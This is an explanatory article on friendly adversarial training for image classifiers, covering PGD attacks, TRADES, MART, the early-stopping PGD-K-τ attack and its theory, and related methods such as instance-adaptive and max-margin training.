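# Benign ("friendly") adversarial attacks in training: how they regularise a model, and how to compare them fairly with standard adversarial training

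## What is adversarial training, and why would anyone weaken the attack?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, harder to fool. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model labels the training pictures correctly. In adversarial training, a second algorithm, called the attack, first alters each picture slightly to push the model toward a wrong answer, and the model then learns the right label for the altered picture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still calls this the most widely used strategy for the purpose.

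Standard adversarial training uses the most damaging alteration the attack can find. Some variants deliberately use a milder one. The best known is friendly adversarial training, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that differs from an ordinary one by so little that a person would hardly notice, but that a model gets wrong. "Hardly notice" is difficult to turn into a rule, so researchers replace it with a numerical limit. The usual limit is the $\ell_\infty$ ball (read "ell-infinity") around the original picture $x$:

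$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x] = \{\, x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every } j \,\}$$

Here $j$ runs over all the numbers that make up the picture, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. The limit applies to each number separately, so an attack may change every number at once, as long as none changes by more than $\epsilon$.

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a radius of 8/255. An image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 before training. A radius of 8/255 lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 colour values, so an attack can combine up to 3,072 small changes.

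### The min-max objective and the attack that approximates it

Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong and small when it is right. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to minimise the average of the worst loss within reach of an attacker:

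$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the altered picture $x+\delta$, whose correct label is $y$. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every allowed change, meaning every $\delta$ with no entry larger than $\epsilon$ in size. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause in the current model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, in practice over the training set. The outer minimum is over $\theta$, so training looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

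For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one small move:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big( x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big) \Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value went up a little. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, plus or minus, so every value moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back to the edge of the ball any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure is descent on the negative of the loss.)

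PGD-K means K such steps. Mądry's team started each attack at a random point near the picture and trained with seven steps of 2/255 each, within a radius of 8/255, which they write as 8. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used ten steps of 2/255, a typical choice since. Four steps of that size are enough to move a colour value from its original to the edge of the ball, so the remaining steps are for revising the direction.

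### What robustness costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a named attack at a stated radius. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and one CIFAR-10 network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20.

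Without adversarial training, a network usually has no measurable accuracy under attack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), an ordinarily trained network labelled 83.46% of clean pictures correctly but none under the PGD-50 attack.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Mądry's wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Later robust models are much better, but the gap remains. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a related architecture. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures, and 7.9 points less where the architectures matched exactly. The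 most robust of them had 93.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models, so differences in training recipe also affect these averages.

Some loss of accuracy on clean inputs is easy to explain. To be robust, a classifier has to give one label to the whole ball around each picture, and a boundary that separates balls has to bend more than one that separates points. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips after every interval of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the flips makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a flip, so an attacker can always succeed.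 A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse. This example proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that one is unavoidable for photographs.

### TRADES and MART

Since there is a trade-off, it is natural to want a dial for it. The same team built one into a training method that they named TRADES. Standard adversarial training (PGD-AT) uses only the altered pictures. TRADES trains on the clean picture and adds a penalty if the prediction changes under attack:

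$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big( f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta) \big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the model outputs, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ; it is zero when they are the same. The second term does not contain the correct label $y$, so the attack in TRADES increases the difference between two predictions, whether or not either is correct.

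The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The original paper writes it as $1/\lambda$, and *SORA* (2026) follows the original recommendation of $\beta = 6$ for CIFAR-10. In the TRADES results that the friendly-training paper quotes for a wide network, increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61%.

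Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced MART in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). It trains on the altered pictures and adds a similar penalty, which has more weight when the model gives a lower probability to the clean picture's correct label. Friendly versions of both methods keep the losses and change the attack.

### The dispute over strength

The min-max objective favours the strongest attack because if the loss is small at the worst point in the ball, it is small at every point, and no allowed change can fool the model. A small loss at a milder point does not guarantee this. Mądry and colleagues also draw on Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. For smooth losses, it implies that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not guarantee this for the gradient at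 an example that falls short of the maximum.

Strictly, the theorem does not apply, because the networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry's team acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers, which suggests that gradient methods would not easily find a much higher loss. They also found that weakening the attack worked badly at large radii, where networks trained on a one-step attack overfitted to it and had no robustness to PGD. They advised using a large network and "the strongest possible adversary". Much of the field still thinks this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists the strength of the training attack among the factors that determine how well adversarial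 training works, though it also warns that the procedure only approximates the worst case.

The argument for milder attacks is that strong ones can produce training pictures that a model struggles to fit. PGD with a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss after the model has misclassified a picture. In the friendly-training paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that this pushes altered pictures of one class deep into the region of another, which they call cross-over mixture. The mixing happens in the network's internal layers, while the pixels barely change. In a small network trained to tell birds from deer, the outputs of a late layer formed two separate groups for clean pictures but overlapped heavily after PGD-20. A model that must fit both the pictures that belong in a region and the altered ones pushed into it has a very hard task, and may become inaccurate on both. On this view, an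 altered picture that has only just crossed the boundary still moves the boundary in the right direction and is easier to fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop PGD at or soon after the first misclassification.

When Mądry's team trained their smallest networks against PGD, a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every picture the same label, although they could learn the task from clean pictures. The team concluded that robustness needs bigger networks. One could equally conclude that the attack was too strong for these networks, and much of the disagreement is about whether to enlarge the network or weaken the attack.

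The attack need not be equally strong for every picture. While developing MART, Wang and colleagues replaced PGD-10 with a one-step attack on 13% of the training set at a time. Robustness tended to fall when those were pictures the model already classified correctly, but hardly changed when they were pictures it misclassified. A weak attack was therefore enough for the misclassified pictures, but some attack was still necessary, because leaving them unaltered cut robustness drastically.

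Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied a different group of pictures, those that the model gets right but that a change of only 0.8/255 can make it get wrong. They note that opinions on these boundary pictures "remain divided", with some methods giving them more weight and others attacking them less. In their test on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack on these pictures to 0.8/255, or dropping it, made almost no difference to robustness, and a suitably small attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining pictures did serious harm. This supports milder attacks, but only on part of the data. The result may also not carry over to a baseline that attacks every picture, because theirs left misclassified pictures unaltered, which had proved very harmful in the MART experiments.

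A model trained on milder attacks may be less robust than it looks. Pang and colleagues found that stopping the attack early during training raised clean accuracy and left accuracy under PGD-10 about the same, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

### "Friendly", "benign" and "kill"

"Friendly" is the usual word in the literature. Zhang's team chose it because they see the mild example as a "friend" among the adversaries. The title of their paper plays on Nietzsche's line "that which does not kill us makes us stronger". To "kill" training means to make it fail. They report that standard adversarial training did fail in their CIFAR-10 runs with a mid-sized network once the training radius went much above 0.06, or about 15/255.

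A "benign" attack in training is the same as a friendly one, but "benign" is a poor search term because it has other meanings. Mądry and colleagues use it for unaltered inputs. *Benign Adversarial Attack* (Sang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it for adversarial examples with a useful purpose, such as CAPTCHAs that only people can read, or photographs altered to defeat face recognition. The paper also proposes using adversarial examples in training, but to make up for a shortage of data.

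Protective uses of this kind have since grown into a field of their own, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys it. One branch studies "unlearnable examples", pictures that their owners alter before release so that nobody can usefully train a model on them without permission. The term could be confused with the examples that friendly training avoids, which an overly strong attack unintentionally makes too hard to fit. Owners of unlearnable examples want training to fail, whereas friendly training weakens the attack so that the model can learn.

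## How does an attack that stops at the first mistake work?

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) uses the same network, loss and parameter update as standard adversarial training, and changes only which altered picture the model learns from. Zhang and colleagues define the choice of picture by an objective that can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it by adding a stopping rule to PGD. The objective and the stopping rule usually agree, but for some pictures they lead to opposite changes.

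### The objective

Standard adversarial training looks for the point in the ball where the loss is highest. FAT looks for the point where the loss is lowest, among those that the model gets wrong by at least a margin $\rho$:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{k} L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the altered picture the model learns from, $y$ is the correct label, and $k$ runs over all the labels. The constraint subtracts the loss for the label the model ranks first from the loss for the correct label. The difference is zero when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

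The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. With this loss, the constraint requires the top-ranked label to be at least $e^\rho$ times as probable as the correct one, or about 10.5% more probable when $\rho = 0.1$. Among the points that qualify, the objective selects the one where the correct label has the highest probability. In the slides of their conference talk, *Friendly Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) call this a "min-min" formulation because the attack and the training both minimise the loss.

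If no point in the ball fools the model by the required margin, FAT uses the point with the highest loss, as standard training does. The two methods therefore differ only on pictures where the attack can fool the model by that margin.

Zhang's team give two reasons for the objective. The first is that someone attacking the finished model wants a wrong answer and gains nothing from raising the loss further, so training against the highest loss prepares the model for an attacker with a different goal. The second is curriculum learning, the practice of training on easy examples before hard ones.

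Raising the loss can conflict with causing an error, as Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In their ten-class example, one alteration leaves the correct label with a probability slightly above 0.1, just ahead of nine equal rivals. The model is still right, although the loss is close to 2.30. Another alteration splits the probability between two labels and leaves the correct one slightly below 0.5, so the model is wrong with a loss of only about 0.69. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first alteration and misses the error, whereas FAT's constraint rules that alteration out.

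Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker should maximise a wrong label's lead over the correct one, while the defender still minimises the usual loss. They do not conclude that attacks should be milder. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the criticism of loss-maximising attacks in almost the same terms. It supports FAT's requirement that an attack cause an actual error, but not its choice of the mildest one.

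### PGD-K-τ line by line

The stopping rule turns PGD-K into an attack that Zhang and colleagues call PGD-K-τ. It starts at the clean picture, with a counter set to $\tau$, and repeats the following round at most $K$ times:

1. Run the model on the current picture. If the label is wrong and the counter is at zero, stop and return the picture.
2. If the label is wrong and the counter is above zero, lower the counter by one.
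3. Take an ordinary PGD step of size $\alpha$.

If the rule never stops the attack, the attack outputs the picture it has after $K$ steps. Each picture in a batch has its own counter, so some may finish after one step while others use all $K$.

The attack checks the model's prediction before each step, so with $\tau = 0$, an image that the model already misclassifies comes back unchanged. The counter goes down only in rounds where the model misclassifies the image, so if a step makes the prediction correct again, the next step does not lower the counter.

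The product $\tau\alpha$ is only a loose proxy for $\rho$, because the step size $\alpha$ is a change in colour values and $\rho$ is a difference between losses. Converting between them requires knowing how fast the loss difference grows as the colours change. That rate varies from picture to picture and during training, so a fixed $\tau$ does not keep $\rho$ fixed.

With $\tau = K$ the counter cannot reach zero before the steps run out, so the attack is plain PGD-K and FAT becomes standard adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues published instructions with their code for running this baseline with `--tau 10 --dynamictau False`, but these options run friendly training instead. The second option is meant to switch off a schedule that changes $\tau$ during training. The code declares it as a Python `bool`, and Python converts any non-empty text to true, including "False", so the schedule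 stays on and overrides the 10. Anyone who used this command for the baseline has therefore compared FAT with itself. The paper's headline tables are not affected, because their baselines come from earlier papers and released models.

The code for *Friendly Adversarial Training* also starts the attack from a different point than the printed algorithm does. By default, it first adds random noise to the clean picture. In the basic version, this noise can change each colour value by up to $\epsilon$, so even a picture that needs no attack steps may differ a good deal from the original. Each later step adds a little more noise to help the search escape local optima.

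The attack runs with the network in evaluation mode, but the parameter update uses training mode. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the network's internal values, uses different averages in the two modes. A picture that only just crossed the boundary during the attack may therefore be back on the correct side when the model learns from it. Pictures deep in the wrong region are less likely to switch back.

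### A worked example

A linear model with two classes shows the arithmetic. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model compute a score $w\cdot x + b$ whose sign is its answer. The margin $m = y(w\cdot x + b)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. For this model the loss difference in FAT's constraint is exactly $-m$:

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}) - \ln(1+e^{m}) = -m$$

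The objective therefore asks for a margin of $-\rho$ or lower, and takes the one closest to zero.

The gradient of a linear model points the same way everywhere, so each PGD step lowers the margin by the same amount, $\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose this amount is 0.1, $K$ is 10, and the ball is just wide enough for ten steps, as it is in the experiments where Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/10$.

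An input starts with a margin of 0.35 and a loss of 0.53. The first three steps reduce the margin to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model still classifies the input correctly. The fourth step reduces it to −0.05, so the model is now wrong. PGD-10-0 stops there, at a loss of 0.72. PGD-10-1 takes one more step, to a margin of −0.15 and a loss of 0.77. PGD-10 uses all ten steps and ends at a margin of −0.65 and a loss of 1.07.

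Two more inputs help compare the attacks with the objective. One starts at a margin of 1.50, too far from the boundary for ten steps to flip it. The other starts at −0.35, so the model misclassifies it before any attack. The objective in this table uses $\rho = 0.05$, and each cell gives the final margin with the loss in brackets.

| Starting margin | FAT's objective | PGD-10-0 | PGD-10-1 | PGD-10 |
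|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.50 (0.47) | 0.50 (0.47) |
| 0.35 | −0.05 (0.72) | −0.05 (0.72) | −0.15 (0.77) | −0.65 (1.07) |
| −0.35 | −0.05 (0.72) | −0.35 (0.88) | −0.45 (0.94) | −1.35 (1.58) |

The exact match in the middle row is a coincidence. A starting margin of 0.31 would also take four steps to cross and end at −0.09. With $\tau = 0$, the attack can overshoot the boundary by up to one step, and each unit of $\tau$ adds another 0.1 to the overshoot.

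The milder example also has less influence on the parameters. The update for a linear model weights the altered input by $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.51 after PGD-10-0 and 0.66 after PGD-10.

The step size matters more than is obvious from the formulas. With the common choice of 2/255 steps in a ball of radius 8/255, an attack on a linear model would reach the edge after four steps. PGD-10 would then end at −0.05 as well, and the friendly attack would be no milder than the standard one. In a deep network the gradient changes direction along the way, so the later steps still have an effect. Even so, one extra step of Zhang and colleagues' usual size, 0.007, covers more than a fifth of a radius of 0.031.

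### Where the algorithm departs from the objective

In the last row of the table, the algorithm does not follow the objective. Following it would move the input three steps back towards the boundary, where the mistake is milder, and reduce the loss from 0.88 to 0.72. But the algorithm never lowers the loss. PGD-10-0 leaves the input where it is, and PGD-10-1 moves it further into the wrong region.

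The algorithm's behaviour is arguably more sensible than what the objective specifies. Taken literally, the objective would replace the clean pictures that the model gets most wrong with easier versions, which would weaken the training signal from them. PGD-K-0 leaves those pictures unchanged, so the model learns from them as in ordinary training. An untrained network with ten classes gets about nine pictures in ten wrong, so the first updates of FAT are close to ordinary training on clean or slightly noisy pictures. Some of FAT's gain in clean accuracy may come from this rather than from its milder adversarial examples.

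Deep networks have another gap, because the ball may contain many points that the model gets wrong. PGD moves in whatever direction raises the loss and, for $\tau = 0$, returns the first error it finds, even though a milder one may lie elsewhere. The search can also fail in the way that Robey and colleagues describe, since PGD-K-τ still follows the cross-entropy gradient and may end at a point that has a high loss but is still classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues end their slides by listing a better way to realise the objective as future work.

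### Raising τ during training

A larger $\tau$ generally lowers clean accuracy and, up to a point, increases robustness. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues start $\tau$ at zero, so that the attack does not overwhelm an untrained network, and raise it by one at fixed epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

Basic FAT on a wide network trains for 120 epochs and raises $\tau$ at epochs 50 and 90, to a final value of 2. The TRADES version trains for 85 epochs and raises $\tau$ at epochs 30, 50 and 70. The MART version raises $\tau$ every 20 epochs until it reaches 4.

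The paper presents FAT as a curriculum that adjusts itself. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to find a mistake, so the training examples automatically become harder. The team found that the average number of steps per picture did rise during training, with small jumps when they lowered the learning rate. They contrast FAT with earlier curriculum methods, which need a schedule set by hand. But the schedule for $\tau$ is also set by hand, and the results on wide networks come from combining that schedule with the automatic adjustment.

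Late in these schedules the attack is no longer very mild. With $\tau = 4$ and steps of 0.007, even a picture that the model misclassifies from the start can move by 0.028, out of an allowed 0.031. The friendly attack can then move a picture nearly as far as the standard one, although it has fewer steps in which to revise its direction. A model that finishes such a schedule has trained first on mild examples and then on fairly strong ones, rather than on mild examples throughout.

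### The versions for TRADES and MART

FAT for TRADES keeps the TRADES loss. As in the original, its attack increases the divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and altered pictures, but when it stops depends on whether the prediction on the altered picture matches the correct label.

This attack begins by adding a tiny random shift to the clean picture. Without the shift, the two predictions would be the same, so the divergence would be at its minimum of zero and the gradient would give no direction.

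The paper gives two different forms of the loss for FAT for TRADES. The equation applies the cross-entropy to the clean picture, as TRADES does, but the pseudocode applies it to the altered one. The released code follows the equation. Anyone who reimplements the method from the pseudocode will train a different model, probably with lower clean accuracy, because no term in that loss compares the model's prediction on the clean picture with the correct label.

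*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) also uses the clean picture, and writes the stopping step in one line. With the symbols used above, it is

$$t_i = \min\{\, t_i^{\text{first}} + \tau,\; K \,\}$$

where $t_i^{\text{first}}$ is the first step at which the model gets picture $i$ wrong. The experiments in that paper fix $\tau$ at 2 and attribute the value to Zhang and colleagues, who in fact raised it from 0 to 3 for their wide TRADES networks. Published results under the name FAT do not all come from the same procedure.

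FAT for MART uses the basic PGD-K-τ attack and the MART loss. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, that loss is

$$-\ln p_y(\tilde{x}) \;-\; \ln\!\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y} p_k(\tilde{x})\Big) \;+\; \beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the altered picture. The second grows when the model is confident in a wrong label. The third is the penalty on changed predictions, weighted by $1-p_y(x)$.

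This weighting does not combine well with an early stop. MART puts the greatest weight on pictures that the model already gets wrong, and with $\tau = 0$ the attack returns these pictures almost unaltered. The model's predictions on the original and returned pictures are then nearly the same, so the divergence is close to zero and the large weight has little effect. In the experiments behind MART, leaving misclassified pictures unaltered severely reduced robustness. The friendly version raises $\tau$ to 4 during training, which may be important because it restores an attack on those pictures. The TRADES penalty also vanishes on them at $\tau = 0$, but TRADES does not give them extra weight.

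### Cross-over mixture

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of stopping early to less cross-over mixture, the overlap of classes inside the network after a full-length attack. Their main evidence is an experiment with pictures of birds and deer, in which they trained an eight-layer network on clean pictures and then attacked it using two methods with the same radius of 0.031. The full-length attack, PGD-20, mixed the two classes, which were separate for clean pictures. PGD-20-0, which stops at the first mistake, mixed them much less.

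The pattern recurred in layers 6, 7 and 8 of the small network. It also appeared in the last layers of a wide network trained on all ten classes, where the team plotted deer, horses and trucks.

A layer has far more than two outputs, so each plot depends on a method that reduces them to two dimensions. One of the two methods the team used, principal component analysis (PCA), projects the data onto the two directions in which they vary most. A projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two groups that are clearly apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in the layer. But two groups that overlap in the plot may still be perfectly separable along a third direction. The plots are therefore better evidence that the clean pictures are separate than that the PGD-20 pictures are mixed, and the argument depends on the PGD-20 pictures being mixed. *A Critical Analysis of the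 Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers widely use PCA to identify clusters, although it is less suitable for that purpose.

The other method, t-SNE, arranges points in the plane so that close neighbours stay close. It reveals groups better than PCA, but the separation or overlap in its plots can be misleading. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that data with arbitrarily weak separation can produce the same plot as data with strong separation. They also show that t-SNE can hide real groups, in a case where adding one point at the mean of two high-dimensional groups destroyed the visible grouping. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) notes that points far apart in the data may land next to each other. PCA and t-SNE have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that their plots agree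 here. A better test would be to fit a simple classifier to the full layer outputs and count its errors on the two kinds of altered picture.

Some of the contrast also follows from how the attacks work. A network trained only on clean pictures has almost no resistance to PGD, so a 20-step attack can push nearly every bird far into the deer region and nearly every deer far into the bird region. An attack that stops at the first mistake leaves the pictures near the border. The last layer decides the label, so its outputs must reflect this difference whether or not it affects training. The plots also come from an early stage, and a network that already resists most attacks might show less mixing. They do not show that mixing makes standard training hard.

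The mixing cannot come from the pictures themselves. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in CIFAR-10. In the closest such pair in the training set, the largest difference in any colour value is 0.212. If an attack can change each colour value by at most 0.031, it can make two pictures identical only when none of their values differ by more than 0.062. No attack within that limit can therefore turn a bird and a deer into the same picture.

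Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfect robust classifier exists if pictures of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. It labels each input according to the class whose pictures are nearest. A picture altered by less than $r$ is still nearest to its own class, so the label stays correct. The proof concerns the whole distribution of pictures, whereas the measurements cover only the training and test sets, and it does not show how to train such a classifier. But it does mean that a single classifier could label all the examples PGD finds correctly.

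In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, standard adversarial training broke down from a radius of about 0.06. The balls around CIFAR-10 training pictures stay disjoint up to a radius of 0.106, or about 27/255, so the cause must lie in the network or the training procedure. Cross-over mixture depends on the network and its stage of training, so a larger network or a gentler start to training might remove it as effectively as a milder attack does.

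### What Theorem 1 proves

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, which they call Theorem 1. It concerns the robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$ of a model $f$, which is the probability that the ball around a random input contains at least one point that the model gets wrong. For any non-negative loss $\ell$ that is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong, the theorem gives the bound

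$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(f(X'),Y)$$

$$\ell^* = \begin{cases} \min \ell(f(X'),Y) + \rho & \text{if } f(X')\neq Y\\[2pt] \max \ell(f(X'),Y) & \text{if } f(X') = Y\end{cases}$$

The first term is the loss on clean inputs. The paper does not specify how to draw the altered input $X'$ in the second term, but the proof works if one uses the upper case when the ball contains a mistake and the lower case otherwise.

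The proof begins with a split that Zhang and colleagues introduced in the TRADES paper. The robust error is the sum of the natural error, where the model is wrong on the clean input, and the boundary error, where it is right on the clean input but wrong somewhere else in the ball. The clean loss is at least 1 on every clean mistake, so its average is at least the natural error. The boundary error is at most the probability that the ball contains a mistake. When it does, $\ell^*$ is at least 1, because even the mildest mistake has a loss of at least 1, and otherwise $\ell^*$ is at least 0. The average of $\ell^*$ is therefore at least that probability, which completes the proof.

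Basic FAT trains only on altered pictures, so it has no clean-loss term and does not minimise the bound as stated. This is harmless because the proof bounds the boundary error by the probability that the ball contains a mistake, which is the robust error itself. The second term therefore bounds the robust error on its own, and adding the clean loss only loosens the bound.

Cross-entropy with natural logarithms does not satisfy the condition on the loss, because a wrong answer can have a loss as low as $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In the worked example, the input with a margin of −0.05 is misclassified but has a loss of 0.72. Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$, which is the same as using base-2 logarithms, raises it to 1.04 and restores the bound. The TRADES paper states the corresponding condition and lists the logistic loss in base 2. A constant factor does not change which model minimises the loss, so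 the rescaling makes no difference in practice.

A more serious assumption is that one can tell whether the ball contains a mistake, since PGD may fail to find one that exists. The training loss then comes from a picture that the model labels correctly and may be well below 1, so the average loss is not guaranteed to bound the robust error. Standard adversarial training has the same weakness, because PGD may also miss the highest loss in the ball.

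Zhang's team describe their bound as tighter than the one behind TRADES, because TRADES maximises the loss whether or not the model is wrong. Apart from the added $\rho$, the friendly loss is smaller than the plain worst-case loss on most inputs that the attack can flip. But the robust term in TRADES compares the prediction on the altered input with the prediction on the clean one, and does not use the correct label. The theorem does not compare the friendly bound with the TRADES bound.

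A tighter bound need not lead to a better model. The tightest possible bound on the robust error is the robust error itself, which is useless for gradient descent because it stays constant under almost every small change of the parameters. The friendly bound partly shares this defect. In the linear model, ten steps can flip inputs at margins of 0.35 and 0.95, so the decision boundary runs through both balls, and the mildest mistake in each has a loss of almost exactly $\ln 2$. A small change in the parameters moves the boundary but doesn't change this loss, so the bound is flat for both inputs. Their worst-case losses, 1.07 and 0.72, fall steadily as the margins grow.

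FAT can still learn from such inputs because its update treats the altered picture as fixed and lowers the loss on it. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for the worst-case loss of a smooth model. It does not cover a minimum over the points that the model gets wrong, because that set changes with the parameters. FAT's updates are therefore not gradient descent on the bound in Theorem 1, and support for the method has to come from experiments.

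## What other ways are there to keep a training attack learnable?

FAT keeps the radius fixed and shortens the search. Other methods deal with hard-to-fit training pictures by changing the radius, the region the attack may search, the order of weak and strong attacks, or the weight of each picture in the update. Most date from 2018 to 2022, and some of their rules are nearly the same as FAT's.

### A radius for each picture

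Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT) stores a separate radius $\epsilon_i$ for every training picture. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, adjust it by a small amount $\gamma$ after each epoch:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \epsilon_i + \gamma & \text{if PGD fails to fool the model}\\ \epsilon_i - \gamma & \text{if PGD succeeds}\end{cases}$$

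Their detailed algorithm first runs PGD at $\epsilon_i+\gamma$ and accepts the larger radius if the model still gives the right label. Otherwise it tries the old radius, and shrinks it only if the model fails there too. It then moves the stored radius part of the way to the new value and runs another attack to make the training example. This takes two or three attacks per picture, while standard training needs one.

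The radius settles where PGD is just beginning to succeed, so the altered pictures end up near the decision boundary, as FAT's do. Pictures the model already gets wrong stay unaltered. An untrained network guesses at random, which would make every radius shrink rapidly at the start. The first ten or so epochs on CIFAR-10 therefore use the same radius for all pictures.

Balaji and colleagues argue that using a single radius for every picture sets the model an impossible task. In their illustration, the ball of radius 8/255 around a picture of a bird also contains pictures of deer that are not in the training set, and a model that labels the whole ball "bird" must mislabel those deer. Yang and colleagues' measurements count against taking this example literally, since the closest training pictures from different classes are almost seven times that radius apart. A weaker version of the argument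 is more plausible, because many of the pictures that received a small radius look ambiguous to a person, while those with a large radius clearly show their class.

On CIFAR-10, with the mid-sized network ResNet-18, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% and lowered accuracy under PGD-1000 from 42.36% to 41.16%. The trade-off was clearer on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the baseline used a training radius of 16/255. IAAT raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 50.99% to 62.71% and its accuracy at a test radius of 4/255 from 50.89% to 61.52%, but lowered its accuracy at 16/255 from 35.82% to 22.72%.

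Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) looks for the boundary directly. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define a picture's margin $d_\theta(x,y)$ as the length of the shortest change that makes the model wrong. (In the worked example of the previous section, "margin" meant a score. Here it is a distance between pictures.) Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i\ \text{right}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} L(\theta, x_j, y_j)$$

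The first sum enlarges the margin of each clean picture that the model classifies correctly, until the margin reaches $d_{\max}$ and the picture stops contributing. The second sum is ordinary training on the clean pictures that the model gets wrong.

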